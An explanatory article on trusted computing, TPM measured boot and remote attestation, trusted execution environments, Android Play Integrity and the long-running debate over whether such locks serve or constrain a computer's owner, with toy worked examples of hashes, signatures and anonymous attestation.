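# Trusted computing, remote attestation and the dispute over general-purpose computers

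## General-purpose computers, and how one can be locked against its owner

Trusted computing is a set of hardware and software techniques that let a computer prove which programs it has started, or refuse to start programs that some authority has not approved. In remote attestation, the computer sends this proof to another party as signed evidence about its software. Banks, game companies and employers use these techniques to keep tampered machines off their services. The techniques can also restrict what owners do with their own machines, and people have argued about that for more than twenty-five years.

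The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (1999), newly formed by Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, promised safer online trade in its founding announcement and said that owners would keep "complete control" over the information on their computers. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, instead expected final control of a PC to pass from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it. The argument has since spread from PCs to phones, and lately to the chips that train AI systems. To follow it, one needs to know why computers are hard to restrict and what a digital lock consists of.

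### One machine for every program

In 1936, when engineers built a separate machine for each purpose, the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could do the work of all of them. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* calls the idea revolutionary for its time. By the end of 1945, groups in Britain and the United States had started building electronic versions.

A general-purpose computer can run any program its memory and speed allow. Its processor carries out a small, fixed set of instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another instruction. A program is a long list of these instructions, stored in memory as numbers next to the data it works on. Loading different numbers makes the machine do a different job, with no rewiring. A program can even imitate another machine, which is how a laptop can run games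 written for a console from the 1980s. Turing (1950) concluded in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new kind of calculation.

This makes a general-purpose computer awkward to regulate. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, compared it with a car. A legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars and the cars will still work, because the phone is a separate part. A computer, by contrast, runs spreadsheets using the same additions, comparisons and jumps that payroll software and games use, so removing the instructions a spreadsheet needs would disable nearly everything else.

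A checker that inspects each program before it starts and blocks those that would, say, copy a protected film cannot be right about every program. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P, sealed off so that P cannot touch the film, and then copies the film. The new program copies the film only if P eventually finishes. The checker's answer for the new program would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle that question for all programs. The logician Henry Rice later extended Turing's theorem to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

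The proof allows for imperfect checkers, such as antivirus software, which catches many bad programs but misses some and flags some harmless ones. A real computer has finite memory, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but in practice it would take far too long. Anyone who wants a guarantee that a computer will not run a certain kind of program has to leave the machine's abilities intact and add software that controls which programs may start. That software runs on a machine somebody else owns, and it works only as long as the owner cannot switch it off.

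### Hashes, keys and signatures

A guard can check whether a program is exactly the one somebody approved, even though it cannot reliably predict what the program will do. Nearly every lock in the history of trusted computing relies on this check.

The basic tool is the hash, a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. The common procedure SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a number of 64 hexadecimal digits that begins 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the rest is just as different. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint for the file. Seth Schoen stressed in *Trusted Computing*, an analysis for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that a hash distinguishes one program from another "without conveying any sort of value judgment".

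A key pair is two matching keys, each of which undoes what the other does. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. In a toy version of the RSA system, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The owner raises any whole number below 33 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone with the public key can recover the original number by raising that remainder to the 3rd power, dividing by 33 and keeping the new remainder. To work out the private key from the public one, an attacker must find the factors of 33, which is easy because they are only 3 and 11. Real RSA keys commonly use a number of about 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor such a number on existing computers in any reasonable time.

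A developer can make a digital signature with a hash and a key pair. Suppose a game's hash is 4. The developer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which is shipped with the game. A phone that has the public key raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 4. It also computes the game's hash and gets 4, so the game starts. If someone has altered the game and its hash is now 5, the phone detects the mismatch and can refuse to start it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact file, but not that the file is free of faults.

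The phone also needs a way to confirm whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a key to a name. For example, the phone maker might sign the statement "the key 33 and 3 belongs to Ada's game studio until 2028". A phone that has only the maker's public key can check that signature, accept Ada's key, and then use it to check her games, so Ada doesn't have to install her key on each phone separately.

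The chain of checks behind the maker's key ends at the root of trust, the component or key that every later check relies on and that nothing else checks. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that on an iPhone this is the Boot ROM, a small program that the factory writes permanently into the processor chip. The Boot ROM contains a public key of Apple's, and nobody, including the phone's owner, can change that key after manufacture.

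### Why the lowest layer decides

A computer's software sits in layers on top of its hardware. Firmware, the software that the manufacturer stores in the machine's own chips, runs first when the power comes on. It then runs the bootloader, a program that finds the operating system and starts it. The core of the operating system is the kernel, which can read and change almost everything on the machine. Applications such as browsers and games run on top of the operating system.

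Whoever controls one layer controls those above it, partly because the lower layers run first. The bootloader copies the kernel into memory before the kernel runs, so it can alter the kernel. After start-up, the upper layers depend on the lower ones for nearly all their information about the machine. An antivirus program, for example, has to get the list of running programs from the kernel. If an intruder has modified the kernel to leave one program off the list, the antivirus program has no independent way to detect the omission. A lock built as an ordinary application is weak for the same reason, since anyone who can replace the kernel can remove it. Over the years, designers have therefore moved locks to lower layers, towards the chip.

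William Arbaugh, David Farber and Jonathan Smith of the University of Pennsylvania worked out how to protect the whole stack on an ordinary IBM PC. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, numbered the layers from 0, a small piece of firmware that the system simply assumes to be sound, up to 5, the user's programs. Their rule fits on two lines:

I₀ = true

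Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ and Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

Here Iᵢ stands for whether layer i is intact, and Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁) is the check that layer i makes on the layer above before handing over control. Layer i hashes the layer above and compares the result with a stored signature. A layer counts as intact only if the one below is intact and the check succeeded, so a single failure makes every layer above it suspect.

When a component failed its check, AEGIS, the system Arbaugh and colleagues built, fetched a clean copy from an add-in card or a trusted computer on the network and then restarted. If it had simply stopped, an attacker could have disabled the machine by damaging one file. They estimated that the checks would add only about a sixth of a second to the start-up time, even on a 90 MHz Pentium processor.

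They noted that the system also stops a new operating system from starting, a side effect they counted among its uses. Installing one changes the boot block, the code on the disk that loads the kernel, so the check fails. The firmware cannot distinguish a virus that has rewritten the boot block from an owner who has installed a different operating system, because each produces a hash that matches no accepted signature.

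An iPhone starts in much the same way. The Boot ROM checks that Apple has signed the bootloader, called iBoot, and iBoot checks the kernel. If the check on iBoot fails, the phone goes into a recovery mode, and the user has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings. Apple's recent Macs use a very similar chain, but Apple says their start-up check also covers security policies that authorised users have configured. The company that builds a chain of checks can therefore leave room for the owner's decisions, as Apple has done on the Mac but not on the iPhone.

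### Three threat models

Security engineers begin a design with a threat model, a statement of the attackers and attacks the design should stop. Much of the dispute over trusted computing arises because people discuss the same mechanism with different threat models in mind.

In the most familiar threat model, the lock protects the owner from an outsider. If a virus rewrites the bootloader, or a thief swaps it for one that records passwords, the signature check detects the change. Hardly anyone objects to this, and Schoen, a critic, agreed that hardware of this kind brings real security benefits.

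A second model treats the owner as the attacker. For example, a film studio that rents out a film for one viewing wants assurance that the customer has not changed the player software, because the customer controls the computer playing the film and is the person most likely to save a copy. Schoen's main complaint was that the designs of 2003 deliberately supported this model, while the public case for them was only about outside attackers. He described the pressure on owners more carefully than Anderson did in his line about control passing to software makers. The specifications did not stop owners from running whatever software they liked, but other computers might then refuse to work with theirs.

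A computer's owner and its user may also be different people. An employer who locks the company's laptops holds the key as their owner, but the lock restricts the employee using one much as a film studio's lock would.

In the third model, a state restricts both the owner and the manufacturer. Advanced AI chips are the current example. The United States has limited their export to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to secure these chips with some means of detecting diversion. According to the bill's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), this could be a feature of the chip or just a periodic inspection at the buyer's site. Either way, the buyer would be under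 suspicion and the manufacturer would have to help.

The same signature check can serve all three. In the toy example, the phone computes 16³, divides by 33 and looks for a remainder of 4. The result is the same whether the owner chose to trust the key 33 and 3, the manufacturer burned it into the chip, or a ministry ordered the manufacturer to put it there. The cases differ in who holds the matching private key and who may change the list of keys the machine accepts. In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) named two ways of building such a machine. Under "lockdown", the machine comes with a fixed set of trusted keys and starts only software signed with them. Under "certainty", which Doctorow wanted for his own computer, the owner picks the keys, and the machine reports what it finds and lets the owner decide.

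The arithmetic is the same in each threat model, but the engineering gets harder. Arbaugh and colleagues assumed an attacker who was unable or unwilling to replace the motherboard or its firmware. That assumption is reasonable for a virus but not for an owner, who has the machine at home, with tools and as much time as the job takes. This is a good reason to put the root of trust inside the processor, but doing so doesn't protect against the manufacturer, which writes the processor's code. A state that distrusts the manufacturer needs something outside the machine, such as inspectors or penalties.

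### Timeline, 1996 to 2026

- 20 December 1996: WIPO Copyright Treaty
- 28 October 1998: Digital Millennium Copyright Act, United States
- 11 October 1999: Trusted Computing Platform Alliance
- January 2001: version 1.0 of the alliance's specification, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001)
- March 2002: Senator Fritz Hollings's bill for mandatory copy protection in consumer electronics
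- June 2002: Microsoft's Palladium project, later the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base
- 8 April 2003: Trusted Computing Group, the alliance's successor, according to Fisher (2003), in *Trusted Computing Group Forms*
- 29 June 2007: Apple's iPhone
- 10 July 2008: Apple's App Store
- 26 October 2012: Windows 8, with support for Secure Boot
- May 2025: introduction of the Chip Security Act in Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)
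- March 2026: approval of the Chip Security Act by the House Foreign Affairs Committee
- 3 December 2026: Senator Tim Scott's consent to adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*

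## How a security chip measures a computer and signs the result

The start-up checks in AEGIS and on the iPhone block any program that fails them. Measured boot uses the same hashes to record what the computer runs. Each stage records the hash of the next stage and then runs it, whatever it is. The record is kept in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component that also stores keys, where later software cannot rewrite it. The Trusted Computing Group publishes the TPM's specification, now at version 2.0. A computer can use the record to unlock its disk only when it has started its usual software, and to prove to somebody else which software it started.

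### Recording each stage

*RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of attestation, points out that another component has to send values to a TPM, which does not inspect anything itself. The first such component, the root of trust, is a small piece of firmware. It hashes the rest of the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and starts the firmware. The firmware then does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the kernel. Engineers call each hash a measurement.

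The TPM has 24 registers for measurements. According to Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, the specification reserves the first eight for the platform, meaning mainly its firmware, and the next eight for the operating system and its services. Software cannot write a value into a register. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, using this rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

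Here H is a hash function and the two bars mean joining two numbers end to end. The registers that record the start-up return to their initial value only when the machine restarts.

In a toy version, let H be the remainder after dividing by 97, and let the register start at 0. The firmware's measurement is 27, the bootloader's is 58 and the kernel's is 41. Extending 0 with 27 gives 27. Joining 27 and 58 gives 2758, which leaves a remainder of 42, and joining 42 and 41 gives 4241, which leaves a remainder of 70. Now suppose someone alters the bootloader, so its measurement becomes 59.

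| Stage | Usual measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement after the change | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Bootloader | 58 | 42 | 59 | 43 |
| Kernel | 41 | 70 | 41 | 73 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value has changed from 70 to 73. The altered bootloader can send the TPM a false measurement for the kernel, but it cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded that before the bootloader ran. To hide the change, it would need a false measurement that brings the register back to 70. In the toy version 38 would work, since 4338 leaves a remainder of 70. With a real hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

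The final number alone doesn't show which components went into it, so the computer also keeps an event log, a list of every measurement in order. The log sits in ordinary storage, where an intruder can edit it. Kuntze and Schmidt's *Trusted Computing in Mobile Action* explains that this does little harm because the intruder can't change the register. Anyone who repeats the calculation from an edited log will get a value that doesn't match the one in the register.

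### Keys that work in only one state

The simplest use of the registers involves no other party. A TPM can encrypt a key so that only the same TPM can decrypt it, and can also require that certain registers hold certain values before it does. Engineers call this sealing. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the chip's two main abilities, along with the registers themselves.

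Sealing is commonly used for disk encryption. BitLocker on Windows and LUKS on Linux can both seal the disk's key to a set of register values. In the toy example, the owner seals the key when the register holds 70. On a normal boot, the register reaches 70 again, so the TPM releases the key and the disk unlocks without a password. If a thief has replaced the bootloader, the register reaches 73, so the TPM does not release the key and the disk stays unreadable.

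Like AEGIS, the TPM cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack. A firmware update changes the register too, and unless the update software has prepared for this, the owner has to type in a recovery key, which on Windows is 48 digits long. Anyone without the key can lose their files.

### A signed report for somebody else

Remote attestation sends the register values to another party. Birkholz and colleagues name three roles in this exchange. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier examines that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. If a bank pays a security firm to check its customers' laptops, the laptop is the attester, the firm is the verifier and the bank is the relying party. One organisation can fill two roles, and a bank may well do its own checking.

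The verifier first sends the laptop a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with the values of the chosen registers, using a private attestation key that never leaves the chip in usable form. The signed result is called a quote. The laptop sends the quote to the verifier along with the event log. If the laptop instead sent a quote saved from last week, when its software was still intact, the verifier would see that the nonce didn't match the one it had just sent.

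The verifier also needs to know that the signature came from a real TPM, not a program imitating one. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, with a certificate from the manufacturer. The endorsement key cannot sign quotes, so the chip generates a separate attestation key (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, *Peacock*, 2026). To link the two keys, the verifier encrypts a secret with the public endorsement key. Only the TPM named in the certificate can decrypt it and complete the exchange.

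A laptop that has been tampered with can still get round the nonce by forwarding the request to an untouched machine and returning that machine's valid quote. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a defence for programs on Intel processors, using a key that only the intended machine's processor can derive. Setting up a secure connection this way took a median of about 1.3 seconds in the prototype, compared with less than 3 milliseconds for an ordinary one.

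### Nearly ten million good states

Suppose a laptop's start-up involves ten components, and each has five versions that the verifier considers good. Any combination is acceptable, so the number of acceptable final values is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

An eleventh component would raise the number of possible final values to almost 49 million. Starting the same components in a different order also changes the final value. In practice, a verifier cannot keep a list of every good value, and a value missing from the list does not show which component caused the mismatch. Thomas and colleagues warn that a single opaque value becomes "unmanageable" once people update components piecemeal.

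Verifiers therefore work from the log. They check the signature and the nonce, repeat the calculation to confirm that the log matches the registers, and look up each entry separately. For the ten-component laptop, this requires only 50 reference values, five per component. A verifier can also ignore registers that don't matter to its decision, or accept any component that a trusted developer has signed.

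Somebody still has to supply the 50 values and keep them current. A 2026 proposal in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* sets out a standard format in which suppliers can publish them. It is based on the premise that not every relying party can realistically be expected to do the checking itself. *Kettle* (2026), a system for proving how software was built, reduces the need to trust the supplier. Its developers publish the source code in a form that anyone can rebuild exactly, so an outsider can recompute the expected measurement before adding it to a list.

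Continuing the checks after start-up adds work. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash files as programs open them and extend a register each time. Keylime, an open-source verifier, compares these hashes with an allowlist. According to Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, a file that doesn't match puts the whole machine into a failed state. *PRA-TLS* cites a 2025 case study of Keylime in which ordinary operating system updates caused false failures. A machine can also pass when it should fail, if the allowlist contains something it shouldn't. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) says attestation is at most "as trustworthy as the policy it attests to".

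The log entries a verifier needs can be split across several files. Lacko and Švenda ran Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and intercepted every message between it and a software TPM. They tested versions of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, from 2020 to 2025, and started each version 1,000 times. The standard event log matched the intercepted traffic for the early stages of startup. But some of systemd's own tools and the Integrity Measurement Architecture kept their entries in two other files, so a verifier with only the standard log could not reproduce all the registers. The key to the encrypted disk was not measured until the researchers switched on an option. These faults are in widely used software rather than in the TPM, but a verifier that doesn't account for them will reject healthy machines.

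### Known software can still be unsafe

A valid quote identifies the software that started, but doesn't show whether that software is safe. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". One example is BlackLotus, malicious software that runs before the operating system. According to Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues, it got past Secure Boot, the PC standard for blocking unapproved start-up software, by using a properly signed bootloader with a known type of vulnerability. The bootloader's hash would have matched a genuine release, so a verifier that still listed that release as good would have accepted it.

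The start-up measurements can also become outdated. A server may run for months between restarts, and an intruder who breaks into its running kernel during that time does not change the start-up registers. Thomas and colleagues built a Linux system that re-examines the running kernel and includes the result in its evidence, which slowed the machine by about 1.3%. Their design is an improvement, but it depends on locking the system down so that only a few components matter, and an ordinary home PC is not locked down in this way. Checking also cannot reveal a component that nobody measured. Lacko and Švenda note that such a component leaves no mismatch between the log and the registers.

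### Proving that a chip is genuine without identifying it

The endorsement key creates a privacy problem because it is unique to one chip. Services that saw it could combine their records and track one computer across all of them. Giving every TPM the same key would prevent this, but the IBM cryptographer Jan Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that if anyone extracted and published the shared key, verifiers could no longer tell a real TPM from a fake.

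The Trusted Computing Group's first solution was a trusted third party, the privacy certification authority. The TPM creates a new attestation key and sends it to the authority with its endorsement key. The authority checks that the endorsement key is on its list of genuine chips and issues a certificate for the attestation key. The service receives only that certificate. A TPM can use a fresh attestation key for every transaction, so two services can't link its transactions by comparing keys. To exclude rogue chips, whose secrets somebody has extracted, the authority can remove an endorsement key from its list if the private key has been published. It can also refuse an endorsement key that is used for suspiciously many requests.

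Camenisch objected that this authority has to be available for every transaction and yet be as secure as one that normally works offline. It can also link each certificate to a specific chip. If it shares its records with a service, or somebody steals them, users lose their anonymity.

Ernie Brickell, Camenisch and Liqun Chen published the second answer, Direct Anonymous Attestation, in 2004. The chip deals with an issuer only once, when the issuer signs the chip's secret number f without seeing it. This signature is the chip's certificate. The chip can then prove to each service that it holds a certificate on a secret number without revealing either.

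It sounds impossible to prove that one knows a number without revealing it, but a small example shows how it works. Let the chip's secret be 7, and do all the arithmetic by keeping remainders after dividing by 23. The chip tells a bank that it knows the power to which 2 must be raised to give 13. (It is 7, since 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13.)

The chip picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The bank replies with a random challenge, say 3. The chip uses its secret, 7, to compute 4 − 3 × 7 = −17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it can add 22 and send 5. The bank then computes 2⁵ × 13³ = 70,304. The remainder when this is divided by 23 is 16, the number the chip sent first. A chip without the secret could have prepared an answer for one challenge but not for all of them. The bank sees the 5 but not the random 4, so it cannot calculate the secret directly. With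 numbers this small it could try every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. The full scheme adds a proof that an issuer has signed the same secret.

The 13 in this example is also how services exclude rogue chips. Each service has its own base number, written ζ, which it can derive from its name, and the chip has to reveal

N = ζᶠ

and prove that it used its certified secret. The bank's base is 2, so it sees 13. A game company whose base is 3 sees 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2. The two companies cannot match 13 with 2 unless they can find f, and for numbers of realistic size nobody knows a practical way to do that. But if someone extracts the secret 7 and publishes it, each company can raise its own base to the 7th power and refuse any chip that produces the result.

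A service can also refuse an N that turns up too often, a sign that many machines are sharing one extracted secret. That works only if the base stays the same for a while, and during that time the service can link a customer's visits. If the chip picks a new random base each time, the service can't link visits, but it also can't count how often a secret is used. Camenisch left this choice to each service's policy. Neither method catches a thief who keeps an extracted secret private and uses it sparingly.

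Adoption of the scheme has been slow. Kuntze and Schmidt thought it promising but too demanding for the hardware of the time. In *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues later found "severe shortcomings" in TPM 2.0's support for it, including incorrect security proofs, and proposed fixes. Sfyrakis and Gross (2020), in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, still judged TPM schemes of this kind complex and difficult to deploy in large networks. Intel, however, adopted an extension of the scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, for its own processors.

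### From a separate chip into the processor

The first TPMs were separate chips on the motherboard, and researchers have eavesdropped on the traffic between such chips and the processor. Many newer PCs instead have a firmware TPM, which runs in a protected part of the processor. Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement for Windows 11, released in October 2021, and a feature familiar mainly from business laptops became standard in Windows PCs. When Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, owners of PCs without a suitable TPM had to replace them, pay for extended updates, change operating systems or go without fixes. Because of the Windows 11 requirement, a company thinking of asking for quotes can expect most of its customers' machines to be able to produce one, though the requirement doesn't make a PC send quotes to anyone.

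Processor makers were meanwhile trying to shorten the list of components that a TPM verifier has to check. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that shields one program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A verifier then needs to check that program and the processor's own protections, and can largely ignore everything else. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), reached ordinary processors in 2015. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The processor sets aside encrypted memory, called an enclave, for the program and measures the program as it loads. A special enclave from Intel checks the measurement and signs it with a key that only this special enclave can use.

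SGX requires developers to split a program into a protected part and an unprotected part. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's later TDX avoid this by protecting a whole virtual machine, which suits cloud computing, where customers rent virtual machines on someone else's hardware. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents. With SEV-SNP, the customer can request a signed report at any time, whereas earlier versions offered one only at launch. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the idea to the graphics processors that run AI models. The graphics processor signs a report about its own state and exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine. These systems protect a virtual machine from outsiders, but Thomas and colleagues caution that Linux inside one is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

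In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) says that enclaves are meant to separate three roles, so that the cloud company runs the chip, the processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The same separation can work against a device's owner. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships an AI model inside its product and releases the key only after attestation, to keep the model secret from attackers who may include the customer.

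In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers used cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from trusted execution environments. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report for software that never ran in a protected environment, and a verifier will accept it until the manufacturer revokes the key. Intel and AMD say these products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and they leave the protection of the hardware to whoever runs the data centre. Schneier rejects that defence, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

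The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's staff and fears only malicious software or other tenants. It is much weaker for a customer who bought the service to avoid trusting the staff, since the staff can open the server. It offers almost nothing to a relying party that suspects the machine's owner.

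## When services demand proof of what a computer runs

Microsoft was designing for relying parties that distrust a computer's owner years before processors had enclaves. Levy (2002) revealed the company's Palladium project in the Newsweek article *The Big Secret* and traced it to 1997, when a manager, Peter Biddle, began thinking about Hollywood's fear of digital copying. Biddle and two colleagues realised that a vault for films in the PC could also protect other information. Bill Gates told Levy that e-mail and documents had turned out to be "far more interesting domains" than music.

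### Palladium, and the part that shipped

Microsoft (2002) announced Palladium as a set of features for a future version of Windows. Palladium would need a new security chip and changes to the processor, the keyboard and other parts. In January 2003 the company replaced the code name with Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). A second kernel, the nexus, would run beside Windows. Programs written for it would have memory that Windows could not read, sealed storage for their secrets, and a protected path to the keyboard and screen. The PC could also attest to which nexus and program it was running.

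Before sending a film, a service could then have asked a PC to prove that it was running the approved player. Levy described e-mail that recipients could not copy or forward, and Word documents that people could read only for a week. The sender would set these rules and the recipient's PC would enforce them.

Many people feared that such a PC would run only what Microsoft approved. Microsoft (2003) replied in a technical FAQ that NGSCB would not help start the operating system and could not block Linux or any ordinary program. It also said users would have the final say over which nexus ran. These assurances did not address Schoen's worry that other computers might refuse to interact with the software an owner had chosen.

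A Microsoft vice president told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million of these PCs before they made a difference. Developers would also have had to rebuild their applications to get the protection. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* reports that Microsoft was rethinking the design by 2004. Among the reasons a product manager gave were feedback from customers and developers and unexpectedly fast progress in chip security.

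A year later, IT World Canada reported that Microsoft had postponed most of it. The next Windows would get only TPM support and Secure Startup. Lemos (2005) explained in *Microsoft reveals hardware security plans* that Secure Startup combined disk encryption with integrity checks, mainly to protect stolen laptops. Microsoft released it as BitLocker. In *Microsoft's BitLocker*, Schneier called it the company's first TPM application and "not a DRM system". BitLocker relies on sealing, so it involves no attestation.

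### Schoen's objection and Owner Override

Schoen published his analysis in 2003, when NGSCB was still due for release. He began by observing that nobody at the other end of a connection can reliably tell what software a computer is running, which few people had thought of as a protection. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but customers who preferred another browser got in by setting it to identify itself as Internet Explorer. Programmers had also worked out Microsoft's file-sharing protocol and written Samba, a free server that Windows PCs treat like a Windows server. With attestation, the bank could demand a signed hash of the browser, and Windows could demand one from the file server, so claiming to be Microsoft's software would no longer work.

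A hash cannot show who changed the software, so the bank could not tell a customer who had installed an ad-blocking browser from one whose computer had a virus. Schoen expected many services to turn people away for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting them to see advertisements.

He overstated one of his complaints, that the public arguments for trusted computing left out its use against owners. Levy had already reported that Microsoft was offering Palladium to film studios and record labels, and the July 2003 FAQ described DRM as enforcing rules a user had accepted, even if the machine's owner later tried to subvert them.

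Schoen's remedy, Owner Override, would let an owner who is physically at the machine and has the right credentials choose the values its attestation reports. In the toy example of the TPM register, a normal start ends at 70 and an altered bootloader changes that to 73. An owner who had altered the bootloader on purpose could have the chip sign 70 anyway. A virus could not meet the override's requirements, so an infected machine would still report 73. The bank would learn whether the software had changed without the owner's knowledge. Employers would keep control of company laptops because they would hold the owner's credentials.

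Schoen acknowledged what this gives up. A game company could not use attestation to keep cheaters out, because a cheater could override it. SETI@home, which sent radio-telescope data to volunteers' computers for analysis, could not be sure that a volunteer had run the real program. A film studio would lose its assurance about the player. Schoen accepted these losses because PCs had never offered such assurances.

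Owner Override would also have made attestation less useful to banks. A fraudster who can talk a customer into moving her savings can probably talk her into using the override, and Schoen conceded that rules protecting people from their own mistakes would stay hard to enforce. Some criminals also attack banks from their own machines, and attestation with Owner Override is worthless against them. The Trusted Computing Group never adopted the idea.

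Defenders of the original design answered that attestation is voluntary because an owner can decline any request or switch the TPM off. Schoen replied that services would require attestation for access, and that owners would then face "an enormous amount of pressure" to agree. He made that prediction in 2003, and it has since been tested on phones.

### A check on an Android phone

Google announced Play Integrity in 2022 as the successor to an earlier attestation service, SafetyNet, which it finally shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Suppose a customer tells her bank's app to send $200 to her landlord. Google's *Make a standard API request* sets out what happens next:

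1. The app hashes the details of the transfer and passes the hash to Google Play's software on the phone.
2. Google Play returns a token, a signed and encrypted message that includes the hash. The app sends it to the bank's server.
3. The bank's server forwards the token to Google, which decrypts it, verifies it and returns a verdict.
4. The bank's server compares the hash with the transfer it received, reads the verdict and decides what to do.

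The hash ties the verdict to one payment. If someone intercepted the request and changed $200 to $2,000, the hashes would no longer match. In attestation terms, the phone is the attester, Google is the verifier and the bank is the relying party. The bank sees Google's conclusions but not a list of measurements.

According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, these conclusions cover whether the app matches the version on Google Play, whether the user installed it from there, and how far Google trusts the phone. That trust has three levels, which Google tightened in May 2025.

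| Level | Requirement on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device with an attestation key from Google; the bootloader may be unlocked and the system uncertified |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a manufacturer's system that Google has certified |
| Strong | Everything in "device", plus security updates within the last year |

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes a certified device as one that has passed hundreds of compatibility tests and shipped with Google's own anti-malware features. A system without Google's software therefore cannot qualify, however secure it is. Google estimated that the changes would cut "device" verdicts by about 0.4% and "strong" verdicts, the top level, by about 14.5%, so a bank that requires a "strong" verdict will turn away many ordinary customers whose phones no longer get updates.

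Google stresses that Play Integrity blocks nobody and that developers choose how to act on the verdict. The *Overview of the Play Integrity API* advises them to study their users' verdicts before enforcement and to consider milder responses than refusal, such as limiting what a user can do. It also acknowledges that abusers collect valid verdicts from real phones and feed them to bots. Android Developers Blog (2025) reported 80% less unauthorised use in apps with Play Integrity features than in other apps. That is Google's own figure, and companies that adopt the check may well have better defences in other respects.

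Apple's counterpart is App Attest. *Establishing app integrity*, a guide from Germany's interior ministry for developers of the country's digital identity wallet, describes how it works. When the user first opens an app, the app generates a key in the iPhone's security hardware, and Apple certifies the key once. After that, the app signs each challenge from the service with this key and includes a counter that must rise by one each time, so the service can detect a replayed answer without contacting Apple. iPhones start only Apple's operating system, and App Attest has no means of approving another.

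### Who gets refused

GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused operating system based on Android's open-source code. It passes Play Integrity's basic level but not its "device" level, because Google has not certified it. Its developers say most apps still work well on it. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, describe real-world adoption of Play Integrity as "poorly understood". The evidence on refusals comes mostly from users and from the GrapheneOS developers, who have an obvious interest.

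Payments cause the most trouble. Google Wallet's tap-to-pay does not work on GrapheneOS. The project points to alternatives in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but about 35% of its users live in North America, which has few (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*). Anderson warned in 2003 that paying online might become inconvenient without a trusted platform, though he was thinking of PCs.

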